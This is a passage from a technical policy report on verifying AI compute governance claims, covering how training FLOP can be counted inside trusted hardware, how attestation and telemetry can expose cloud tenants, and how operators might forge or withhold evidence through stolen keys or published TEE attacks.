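If each training step processes 4 million tokens, it takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (4 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the run passes the threshold after about 4.2 million steps. The program counts the steps, multiplies by the FLOP per step and outputs only "yes" or "no". The regulator does not learn the model's size, its data or the exact FLOP total.

Asking too often would reveal more. If the regulator asked every day and the answer changed on day 293, it could work out that the tenant was using about 40% of the GPUs' peak speed, which competitors would like to know. A single answer at the end of training avoids this.

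The program must also keep its count across interruptions. A run of this length stops and restarts many times from saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a dishonest tenant could reset the count to zero at each restart. One defence is to link the stages, as Chantasantitam and colleagues link their records. For each stage, the program signs the hash of the starting weights, the hash of the final weights and the FLOP used in between. If three stages used 4 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a final program would check that each stage's starting hash matches the previous stage's final hash, add the stages to get 9 × 10²⁴, and output "no". The chain has to begin with random weights, or with an existing model whose own training FLOP are included in the sum.

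Nobody appears to have tested this on 1,000 GPUs, which would fill 125 servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect that each machine could sign for its own share of the data, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work.

### The guarantee processor

The FlexHEG proposal would leave the counting to the guarantee processor in each AI chip's sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch how many such processors could count FLOP together:

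1. Each AI chip switches off and on again, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor chooses a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The guarantee processor adds up the operations that its chip performs.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed to the data, with a count for each.
4. The receiving processor merges this list with its own. Where the two lists differ, it keeps the higher count.

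The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total on chip A would be 5,000 because it would count A's work twice. The list gives the correct total of 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a list of a million chips takes only about 30 megabytes.

At the end, the processors can combine these details into a signed statement that the tenant trained the model with fewer than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the actual number. They could produce other statements the same way, such as which datasets went into the model.

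A tenant could try to disguise the results of one run as training data for the next, so that the second run's FLOP count starts too low. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". They suggest that an auditor inspect incoming data, or that the system accept only data whose hash is at least a few months old. If each run may use 10²⁶ FLOP and must then wait three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take ten runs and at least 30 months. The delay would also affect honest developers, who couldn't train on fresh data without an audit.

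Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a chip maker starts work. Data centres could deploy a modified network card sooner, because they could add it to existing servers, but an attacker might be able to disconnect it from the AI chip more easily.

### Proving that something did not happen

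Even a perfect version of these systems could not show that no prohibited training took place, because a TEE proves only what ran inside it. A tenant could train a small, legal model inside a TEE, collect a true signed statement that the training stayed below the limit, and train a much larger model on other chips.

A regulator can avoid part of the problem by requiring developers to prove that every model on the market has an unbroken chain of training records. Splitting the work among several clouds would then gain the tenant nothing, because each stage would have to start from weights that already have a record. This approach suits product regulation, where developers need approval to sell. It does not catch a model that a company or government uses in secret, and models trained before the rule would have no records.

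*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes the alternative approach of accounting for every chip. If the party under inspection can show that all of its large-scale computing went into permitted work, none remains for prohibited work. Accounting for all of it is difficult. In 293 days, the 1,000 H100s in the example could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed, but the training record accounts for only 10²⁵. The missing 1.5 × 10²⁵ alone exceeds the limit. Most of it is probably time the GPUs spent waiting for data, but the totals alone cannot rule out a second run.

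Accounting for time is safer. The regulator would ask which software ran on each GPU during each hour, and whether that software could have done anything else. Confidential mode helps because a GPU belongs to one virtual machine at a time and the measured software can refuse other jobs. But the GPU signs only its present state, so someone else has to vouch for the hours between jobs. Today the operator would do that, using its rental and power records. Petrie and colleagues would have the guarantee processor confirm that a chip was idle.

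The account also has to include customers whose work doesn't interest the regulator. If a weather service rents half of a data centre and provides no records, the regulator cannot rule out that the half was used for training. Every customer would therefore have to run measured software and accept any slowdown it causes.

The total is harder to check when a tenant splits work across clouds. Suppose the tenant rents 250 H100s from each of four companies. At 40% of peak speed, each group alone would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they need 293 days. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud companies should report in a standard form so that a regulator can combine their figures. Each company could send its encrypted rental records to a checking program that adds them up and reveals only whether the total exceeds the limit. The program would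 still need a way to link the four customer accounts to the same company, and a tenant could hide that link by renting through four shell companies.

Chips that no regulator knows about are the hardest part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house about 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

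Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The cluster in the example has a tenth as many GPUs and could pass the EU's threshold in under ten months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better methods for distributed training may also make small clusters useful when combined.

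New chips are much easier to track because TSMC makes almost all of the advanced ones and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a strict tracking system could cover future production, and that searching for hidden chips would then matter mainly at the start of an agreement. That is plausible, but a hidden stock of older chips could remain useful for years.

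Signed evidence can support the claim that a particular model stayed below a limit. To support the claim that a company trained nothing above that limit, the regulator also needs a chip registry, reliable customer identities and inspections. To support the same claim about a whole country, it would also need intelligence work to look for undeclared sites.

### Does anyone still have to see the tenant's code?

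In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that cloud companies could already estimate how much computing a customer used and whether the customer was training a model. They said more detailed checks, such as which model a customer had deployed or what data it had trained on, were "largely not possible without directly observing confidential customer code or data", but that TEEs might make them possible after some development work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also treated private verification of workloads as unsolved.

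For a model that fits on one server, that judgement is now out of date. Schnabl's and Chantasantitam's teams have carried out the kinds of checks that Heim and colleagues had in mind, without revealing the weights or data to the party that wants the answer. In a safety test, the tenant's weights enter the checking program as data. If the model's design is public, nobody outside the company has to read its code.

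Training is different because it runs on the tenant's own software. A hash shows which training code ran, but only someone who has read the code knows whether it counts tokens accurately or can run a second job in the background. Developers treat this code as a trade secret and change it often.

A tenant could keep its code from the regulator in several ways, but each has a drawback. An independent laboratory could read the code under a confidentiality agreement, but it would have to review every important change. The tenant could use a standard, public training framework and keep only its data and settings private, but this would restrict its research. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running a language model locally to review records of the work and report only its conclusion. The model could review the code in the same way, though a tenant might write code designed to fool it. A guarantee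 processor would record the operations themselves, whatever the code looked like, but nobody has built one.

The 2024 judgement still mostly holds for frontier training. Someone still has to examine the tenant's code, but it no longer has to be the regulator or the cloud company.

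## What identities and readings reveal about tenants

A GPU's attestation reports and its power and utilisation readings can expose tenants even though they contain no tenant data. Each report identifies the chip, so someone who collects enough of them can work out who rented which server and when. The readings can show whether a tenant is training a model and sometimes what kind. The fourth condition for a shared root is that evidence must not expose tenants in these ways.

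### Matching two records by certificate

Each time the tenant's verifier checks a GPU, it reads that chip's unique certificate, and an export auditor who checked the chip's signature would see the same one. In the running example, the two records could come together like this:

1. In January, the operator passes an export audit. The auditor's file lists the certificates of the eight GPUs, the operator's name and the data centre's address.
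2. On 3 March, the tenant rents the server. A key broker in the tenant's own office sends the GPUs' evidence to a verification service. The service's log now holds the eight certificates, the time and the office's network address.
3. Someone with both files matches the certificates' serial numbers and concludes that this company started work in that data centre on 3 March.

The tenant can be linked to the server only by matching the two files. Matching them also reveals more over time, because a careful tenant attests again whenever it starts a confidential virtual machine. If the office checks eight GPUs in March and 400 in June, a competitor with both files could see how fast the company is growing.

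A regulator may be entitled to some of this information. The US rule on remote access gives it a reason to ask about customers with Chinese parent companies. But matching certificates would expose every customer, including those the rule doesn't cover.

A report made while the tenant's job is running also shows that the GPU is in confidential mode, so someone is probably renting it, and identifies the driver version. The driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so the tenant may have chosen the version. If only one tenant still uses an old version, an auditor could recognise that tenant on any server. The operator can't delete the version without invalidating the GPU's signature, which covers the whole report. To keep the version from the auditor, a verifier that both sides trust would have to check the full report and forward only the chip's identity and a "pass" result.

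### What Nvidia learns from each check

A tenant that uses Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service sends the company all of this evidence. A local verifier keeps the report itself private but, as Gu and colleagues found, still contacts Nvidia to check for revoked certificates and get the expected measurements. Nvidia could learn from these requests which chip someone is checking, when, from which network address and with which driver. The tenant cannot confirm whether Nvidia keeps a log.

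Three changes would reduce this without new chips:

- Nvidia could publish a signed list of all revoked certificates. Each tenant would download the whole list and search it privately. Websites had the same problem, and Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, closed its certificate-status service in 2025 partly for privacy reasons.
- The operator could fetch a signed status for every GPU once a day, rented or not, and hand the relevant ones to its tenants. Nvidia would then see the same requests every day, whoever was renting.
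- The tenant could send its requests through a relay. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, use the anonymity network Tor this way in a system for collecting performance data from GPUs, with a new route for each submission. A relay hides the tenant's address, but the request still identifies the chip.

### Short-lived keys from an intermediary

All three changes leave the chip's permanent identity in the report. Designers of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs, dealt with this in the early 2000s by separating the permanent key from the keys that sign reports. Applied to a GPU, their method would work like this:

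1. The GPU generates a fresh attestation key.
2. It uses its permanent identity to prove to an intermediary that the new key is inside a genuine GPU that Nvidia has not revoked.
3. The intermediary signs a certificate for the new key. The certificate lasts one day and describes its holder only as "a genuine Blackwell GPU".
4. The GPU signs the tenant's report with the new key. The tenant never sees the permanent certificate.

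The GPU uses a different key the next day, so two verifiers can't match their records. Nobody needs to query a chip's revocation status either, because the intermediary can stop issuing certificates to a compromised chip, and its last certificate soon expires.

The weakness is that the intermediary knows which permanent identity is behind each short-lived key, and a government could order it to hand over this information. If Nvidia ran the intermediary, tenants would be hidden from regulators but not from Nvidia. The intermediary would learn less if every GPU requested a new certificate daily, because it could then infer nothing about rentals from the requests.

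Nvidia's current design has no intermediary between a GPU's attestation key and its permanent identity, and the key probably stays the same until the GPU's firmware changes.

### Direct anonymous attestation

Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation in 2004, a scheme that needs no trusted intermediary. It is a type of group signature that lets a chip prove it belongs to a group, such as all genuine Blackwell GPUs, without revealing which member it is.

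1. The chip picks a secret number *f*. An issuer checks that the chip is genuine and signs a membership credential for *f* without learning *f* itself.
2. With each report, the chip attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential.
3. The verifier checks the proof using one public key that covers the whole group.

The proof looks different every time, so even the issuer can't tell that two reports came from the same chip. Sometimes a verifier does need to know that, for instance to count chips. The scheme therefore lets the verifier supply a label, which the chip converts into a number *b* and combines with its secret:

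pseudonym = *b*ᶠ mod *p*

Suppose *p* = 23 and the chip's secret is 6. If the regulator's label gives *b* = 2, the pseudonym is 2⁶ mod 23 = 18 whenever the regulator uses that label. If the tenant's label gives *b* = 3, the pseudonym is 3⁶ mod 23 = 16. The regulator can recognise the chip when it sees 18 again, but can't match 18 to the tenant's 16 without knowing the secret. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the secret by trial and error.

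Anonymity makes a stolen secret more dangerous. Nvidia can revoke an ordinary certificate by its serial number, but if a thief extracts the secret from one anonymous chip and doesn't publish it, nobody knows which credential to cancel. A verifier that uses no label also can't distinguish a thousand fakes using that secret from a thousand real GPUs, whereas with a fixed label the fakes would at least all share one pseudonym.

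Intel used a related scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID, for SGX, an earlier type of TEE. It closed the service supporting that scheme in 2025 and moved to certificates that identify each machine. Those certificates also support TDX, so hiding the GPU's identity would achieve little if the processor's report could still be used to identify the server.

### Why export audits need names

Anonymous attestation for a group containing every H100 would not help an export auditor, because a smuggled H100 is still a genuine member. The auditor needs serial numbers to compare with the sales records.

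A smaller group would partly help. Suppose Nvidia issued a separate credential to the 800 GPUs it sold to one operator. With a fixed label, the auditor should receive 800 different pseudonyms. If it received only 792, it would know that eight GPUs had not replied, but not whether they were a missing server or faulty cards the operator had sent back for repair. Each legal resale would also need a new credential. A group with a single owner also offers little anonymity, since it reveals the operator.

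A better arrangement would give each GPU a named signing key for audits and a short-lived or anonymous one for tenants, both certified by the same root. The serial numbers in the auditor's file would then not appear in the tenant's verification log, so nobody could use them to match the two records. Auditors could collect reports from every GPU on a fixed schedule, so that the timing revealed nothing about who was renting. Nvidia does not offer this two-key arrangement today, and adding it would need at least new firmware. Its present certificates link the audit and tenant uses of the root of trust.

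### What readings show about the work

Removing serial numbers doesn't make telemetry anonymous, because the readings themselves can be distinctive. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud companies already collect data on power use and network traffic between machines to keep their services running. Some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. The paper cites classifiers that used such data to reach 95% accuracy on AI workloads covering ten model designs.

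The data behind that figure suggests it measures accuracy at identifying which network design a training job uses, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats it as accuracy at spotting AI training. Identifying the design matters more for privacy. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs, all of them AI training, on a university cluster of Nvidia V100 GPUs. The classifier had to work out which of 26 network designs each job used, given 60 seconds of readings from seven sensors covering utilisation, memory, temperature and power.

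The best baseline method was right 93% of the time when it used a minute of sensor readings from the middle of the job, which it reduced to 28 numbers describing how the sensors varied together. For the first minute, the best accuracy was 83%, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data in much the same way.

The researchers worked under cooperative conditions, running standard networks themselves on one type of hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that real workloads vary more, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A mistake also reduces that customer's privacy, because the natural next step is to examine its work more closely.

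More recent experiments ask whether a GPU is training a model at all:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the processor. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Five seconds of data worked almost as well as 30. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.
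- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because the GPU draws less power when it updates the model's weights.

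Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never touches weights, data or settings, which is fair as far as the contents of the work are concerned. But five of Tang's seven sensors measure nearly the same things as their method does, and those readings were enough to tell network designs apart. Someone who held the raw data could analyze it for purposes that the regulator and tenant never agreed to.

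Faster readings can reveal still more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover network designs and weights. They also cite attacks that reconstructed users' text from the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. One power reading a minute is far too coarse for these attacks.

Confidential mode hides some of these signals from the operator, but the operator can still meter the server's power cable or measure how much encrypted data crosses the network. A reporting rule would mostly give more parties access to these signals, possibly including a foreign government.

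### Timing and memory probes

Regulators could also measure a GPU by giving it work to do. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, February 2026) tests this for cases where neither the server nor the GPU is trustworthy. A challenger sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the reply. If another job is competing for the same parts of the chip, the reply takes longer.

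| Probe | What the GPU has to do | What a slow reply suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Search for an input whose hash is below a target | Another job is using the memory and general-purpose cores |
| Delay puzzle | Carry out many steps that must run in order | Another job is using the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large tables of numbers | Another job is using the tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic |
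| Memory test | Hash scattered parts of a large file kept in the GPU's memory | Something has pushed part of the file out |

On a T4, an older and smaller GPU, a language model taking up 9 GB slowed the hash puzzle more than one taking up 2 GB. On an H100, the researchers ran the memory test 550 times with a 60 GB file. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the file was in the server's memory instead of the GPU's. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed part of the file out of the GPU's memory and visibly slowed the replies.

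The timing of these probes indicates when a model is running, roughly how big it is and which circuits it uses, even though the probes never read the tenant's data. Monfared and colleagues leave open how much this reduces tenants' privacy, and they give no rates for false alarms or missed jobs. The memory test also leaves less room for the tenant's model. With 60 GB of an 80 GB H100 reserved, the remaining 20 GB can hold about 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, and fewer once working memory is included.

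In confidential mode, the GPU is assigned to one virtual machine, so the tenant would have to run the probes itself. The tenant would then be helping to measure its own model for a regulator, with no agreed limit on what the timings reveal.

### Why confidential mode turns the counters off

Full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing.

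A simple case shows how. Suppose the GPU multiplies a list of *n* numbers by an *n* × *n* table of weights, which takes about 2*n*² operations. Someone reads the counter for arithmetic operations before and after, and finds that it has risen by 33,554,432:

*n* = √(33,554,432 ÷ 2) = 4,096

Whoever reads the counters now knows the width of that layer without having seen any weights. Repeating this for every layer would reveal much of the model's design. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system used 24 such counters to identify families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, although reading the counters made the work at least 13 times slower.

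Compute metering would rely on the same kind of count, but a regulator checking a training threshold needs only the total for a whole run. The meter could add up the operations inside the chip and release nothing until the run ends. Metering conflicts with confidential computing on present hardware because Nvidia's counters are either open to software or off.

Even the sum reveals something. Suppose a regulator learns that a run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a competitor who obtains the figure guesses that the tenant used 15 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens then gives:

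(9 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) = 10¹¹ parameters

That is a 100-billion-parameter model. A signed answer of "below 10²⁵" would have satisfied the rule without allowing this calculation.

*Penrose*, whose authors include Nvidia staff, protects counter readings by combining them across many users. Each GPU samples its counters rarely, sorts the results into 128 ranges and encrypts the tallies. A separate server adds the tallies together while they are still encrypted, and the chip designer can decrypt only the total:

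Encrypt(*a*) × Encrypt(*b*) = Encrypt(*a* + *b*)

In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, McDougall and colleagues' system covered over 99% of applications within eight hours and slowed them by 0.045% on average. They rejected differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, because the noise spoiled the fine detail that chip designers want. The system's protection depends on the server and the chip designer not colluding.

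A regulator could use this approach to estimate how much training a country's data centres do. It would not help the regulator check a single tenant, because it is designed to hide individual results. It also gives tenants little protection in small groups. If a total covers only two tenants, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's.

### Counting the bits

The number of bits a regulator receives puts an upper limit on what it can learn. One bit distinguishes two possibilities. A yes-or-no answer every day therefore reveals at most 30 bits in 30 days. An 8-bit power reading can take 256 values, and one reading a minute gives up to:

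60 × 24 × 8 = 11,520 bits a day

Other schedules vary enormously, as these limits for a single GPU show:

| What the regulator receives | Upper limit per day |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit |
| One power reading an hour, rounded to eight levels | 72 bits |
| One 8-bit power reading a minute | 11,520 bits |
| Nine 8-bit readings a second | About 6.2 million bits |
| 8-bit samples from a probe running at 10 million samples a second | About 7 trillion bits |

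The actual leak is usually much smaller, because most readings can be predicted from earlier ones. If a regulator asks every day whether a run has passed its limit, the answer can change only once. Thirty daily answers therefore have only 31 possible histories, which is about 5 bits.

The limits matter most if someone hides data in the readings on purpose. Malicious software inside the tenant's virtual machine could send data out by varying the GPU's workload, and so its power draw. At one 8-bit reading a minute, copying the 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits of Llama 3.1 8B would take more than 28,000 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take 32 readings, or about half an hour, if the software could control the power precisely. With one yes-or-no answer a day, the key would take more than eight months.

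Even a few bits can do harm. Fewer than 5 bits are enough to identify one of Tang's 26 network designs, and a tenant may have only one fact it wants to hide. The bit count is also valid only if answers arrive at fixed times, because an early or late reply can carry information too. With those cautions, the fourth condition can hold for occasional answers to agreed questions, but not for a continuous feed of detailed readings.

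### Coarser, later and fewer readings

Averaging readings over a longer period hides the fast patterns that detectors rely on. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this on simulated power data for a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. The paper's detector found nearly all ordinary training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. It found only about a third when the meter took one reading a second or averaged over one second.

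The reason is that an average over one full cycle includes both the high and the low part. For a rhythm of *f* cycles a second and an average over *τ* seconds, the fraction of the swing that survives is:

|sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)|

When a rhythm repeats once a second, half-second averages keep 64% of its swing and one-second averages remove it. One-minute averages leave at most about 0.5% of any rhythm at that speed or faster. This averaging protects the tenant, because the rhythm depends partly on the model's size and how the tenant divides the work among its GPUs, but it also removes the signal the regulator was looking for.

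Slow readings still show when a tenant is busy. Slow readings from several sensors on each GPU may also be enough to identify training, as Rahman and Tajdari found with one reading a second. A regulator that wants to know only whether training took place could run a classifier next to the chip, as a checking program, and receive one answer a day. Rahman and Tajdari note that if the operator is dishonest, this requires tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel and proof that the right classifier is running.

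Delaying the release of readings makes a leak less valuable but doesn't reduce the number of bits leaked. A competitor gains less from learning in June that a company began a large training run in March than from learning it at the time. But a three-month delay would also make the readings useless for stopping a prohibited run in progress, so delay suits periodic audits better than enforcement.

Size thresholds probably protect the most tenants with the least burden on the regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes starting with how much hardware each customer has rented, because only a few customers have enough for frontier training. Those customers would declare what they were doing, and the cloud company would check the declarations against readings. The tenant with eight GPUs would need about a century to reach the EU's threshold, so a regulator applying that rule has no reason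 to collect its readings.

Storage limits matter because classifiers improve, so a record that reveals little today may identify a tenant's model in two years. Nvidia keeps Fleet Intelligence data for 365 days by default. At one 8-bit reading a minute, that would be about 4.2 million bits for each GPU, while keeping readings for 30 days would reduce it to about 346,000. An auditor following a ten-month training run would need more than 30 days of history, but it could keep a signed running total and delete the underlying readings. The tenant has no technical way to confirm deletion once the readings have left the data centre.

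## Whether the evidence can be forged or withheld

The fifth condition for a shared root is that nobody can forge or withhold the evidence without being noticed. This matters because a regulator that collects only a few short answers, to protect tenants, has little else to rely on if one of them is false. Nvidia designed its attestation for the narrower purpose of protecting a tenant from the company that runs the server.

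### Two threat models

Confidential computing assumes an honest tenant and a possibly dishonest operator. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may control the server's operating system and hypervisor, load other firmware onto the GPU, watch the connections and pull the GPU out of the machine. They note that the GPU does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the server can stop the GPU from working at any time. They also exclude sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside. Those attacks are difficult and will often ruin the chip.

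A regulator has to consider the case where the operator and the tenant both want to hide a prohibited training run. They have no secrets from each other, so they need only a false signed statement, not a way to break into the tenant's virtual machine. They own or control all the hardware that produces the signed statements.

| | Protecting a tenant | Proving a claim to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
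| Who might cheat | The operator | The operator and tenant together, perhaps with a government's help |
| What they want | The tenant's weights and data | A false report that passes, or a missing one that nobody questions |
| Time with the chip | Mostly the length of a rental | The chip's working life |
| Cost of ruining a chip | The tenant's job stops, which may raise suspicion | The price of one chip |
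| Who would complain | The tenant | Nobody at the site |

The difficulty of opening a chip package protects a tenant better than it protects a regulator. An operator with 800 GPUs could afford to destroy ten while learning how to extract a key from the eleventh. According to a RAND analysis quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

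### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

The breaks that researchers have published differ mainly in whether a software update could repair them.

Some flaws could be repaired. In April 2026, AMD disclosed a flaw in the firmware behind its SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines. According to Tom's Hardware, it let a malicious cloud company read a tenant's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as moderate, at 5.9, and lists the firmware updates that fix it. In August, Intel (2026) released updates for high-severity flaws in TDX that might have exposed data or given an attacker extra privileges. On the same day, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed that an attacker with physical access might be able to run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD considers this attack outside its threat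 model but issued fixes.

Other attacks remain unfixed. Two published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, exposed the attestation keys of Intel's older SGX technology on servers with an earlier type of memory. Intel replied that its memory encryption is not designed to protect against such attacks. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that in another attack, TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, researchers from Purdue and Georgia Tech extracted keys from current Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With stolen attestation keys, they could also defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation and run AI work without any TEE protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers these attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations,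 for the same reason. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reports another attack that breaks both companies' systems, carried out by someone with physical access to the server and control of it.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that guarding against physical access is the point of these products. The chip makers can answer that they published their exclusions in advance. A tenant renting from a large cloud company with guarded buildings might reasonably accept those exclusions, but a regulator can't, because it wants to check the same people who guard the building.

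A protocol flaw reported in July 2026 affects several vendors' products, including Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. The protocol, attested TLS, combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection so that a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The Internet Engineering Task Force is adding formal verification, meaning mathematical proof of a protocol's properties, to its standards work. SC Media UK's version of the story, published under the same title, adds that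 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency is among those questioning whether confidential computing can give a country real control over its data. That version includes no reply from Meta or Edgeless.

A diverted connection would expose the tenant's secrets. A regulator, by contrast, could receive a genuine signed report that describes a different machine from the one it believes it is connected to. If the regulator checked each chip's certificate against a registry, it would at least know which chip had signed the report.

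### One stolen key, two failures

None of these attacks took a key from an Nvidia GPU. After TEE.fail, an auditor could still rely on an H100's own report for its identity and firmware. Claims about a tenant's software are much less reliable, because on Hopper and Blackwell they also depend on the CPU's report.

Someone who extracts the attestation key from the processor in the running example's server can sign a report that describes an ordinary machine as a confidential one. The tenant's key broker accepts the report and sends the thief the key that decrypts the tenant's weights. The thief can also use the attestation key to sign a safety-test score for a test that never ran, so the regulator can no longer rely on scores signed with that key. *πCreds* (2026), which describes a system for proving facts about private data with TEEs, says that extracting an attestation key "completely invalidates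 attestation guarantees".

A stolen GPU key would undermine claims about the chip in the same way. If the operator could copy the key onto a small computer near the landmark in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could answer on time while the GPU ran in China.

The number of keys a cheat needs depends on whom they want to fool. Most tenants will accept any genuine GPU in the right state, so one stolen GPU key could be used against many of them. An export auditor with a registry expects particular chips, so an operator who sold 800 GPUs would need all 800 of their keys to pretend it still had them. Export evidence is therefore harder to forge in bulk, as long as the auditor checks the chips' identities and doesn't just count valid signatures.

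Sharing a root also gives people a new reason to attack it. A government that wants to hide diverted GPUs might pay for a method of extracting their keys, and criminals or spies could later use the same method against tenants who have nothing to do with export controls. Each GPU would need separate roots for audits and tenants, because if both keys derived from one fused secret, an attacker who reached that secret could obtain both.

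### Limiting the damage

Each Nvidia GPU has its own identity key, so stealing one key compromises only one chip, and Nvidia can revoke that chip's certificate without affecting the others. But Nvidia must first learn of the theft. A tenant whose weights leak may eventually alert Nvidia, while an operator and tenant who stole the key together will not. Revocation also works badly when a whole generation of chips is vulnerable, because Nvidia must either revoke every certificate, which shuts out all the honest users, or accept that some reports may be false.

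Firmware updates renew the GPU's attestation key, and a verifier that requires the new firmware version will reject anything signed with the old key. This locks out a thief who has only the old key, but one who has the fused secret could derive the new key too, and then only revocation would help.

AMD gives verifiers a minimum version value to require as protection against its April flaw. On EPYC 9004 processors the minimum is 0x1C (28 in decimal), so a verifier should reject any report with a lower value. TEE.fail has no such minimum because there is no fix.

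An update also doesn't make earlier evidence trustworthy. AMD's first fixes for the April flaw are dated 26 November 2025, and it published the flaw on 14 April 2026. A regulator holding training records signed on AMD machines in mid-2025 would have learned only in April 2026 that the operator might have forged them. A tenant can update, attest again and carry on, but the regulator has to decide whether to trust the old records. It can do that more confidently if it also has power and rental records for the same period.

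Another sign of key theft is the same GPU identity appearing in two places at once. Suppose landmarks in Kuala Lumpur and Frankfurt challenge the same GPU identity at the same moment, and each gets a correct signature within 4 milliseconds. Each reply must have come from within 600 km, and the cities are about 10,000 km apart, so at least two devices hold the key. A careful cheat would avoid detection by keeping the real GPU off the network. Spotting duplicates also requires someone to compare checks from different tenants and auditors, and that kind of matching exposes tenants.

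Physical inspection catches the careful cheat, because a copied key can't put a GPU in a rack. Suppose an operator has secretly sold 40 of its 800 GPUs, or 5%, and answers for them with stolen keys. An inspector who asks to see 60 at random will find at least one missing with a probability of about:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the operator has sold only the eight GPUs from one server, or 1% of the total, the same visit has a 45% chance of finding that GPUs are missing. Sampling works well against large diversions but rather poorly against small ones.

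### Identifying a GPU by its timing

A regulator would be less exposed to a stolen key if it could recognise a GPU without one. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, propose using the chip's physical layout. A GPU contains many small processing units, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory. Their method works like this:

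1. A program on the GPU measures these delays and builds a map of them.
2. It summarises the map and hashes the summary together with the program's code, its settings and some network measurements. The result is a "topology certificate".
3. A verifier compares the summary with one recorded earlier for the same GPU. It needs neither a GPU of its own nor a key from Nvidia.

The maps are very stable. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card, the typical reading varied by 0.09 clock cycles. The maps also show what kind of chip produced them. A B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, and reaching memory on the far piece took 308 cycles, compared with 278 on the near one. An older V100 showed no such split.

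It is less clear that the method can tell apart two chips of the same model, which is what an auditor needs. Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. Their classifier distinguished two Blackwell chips with 100% accuracy, but these were different products. For chips of the same model, they rely on earlier research by others.

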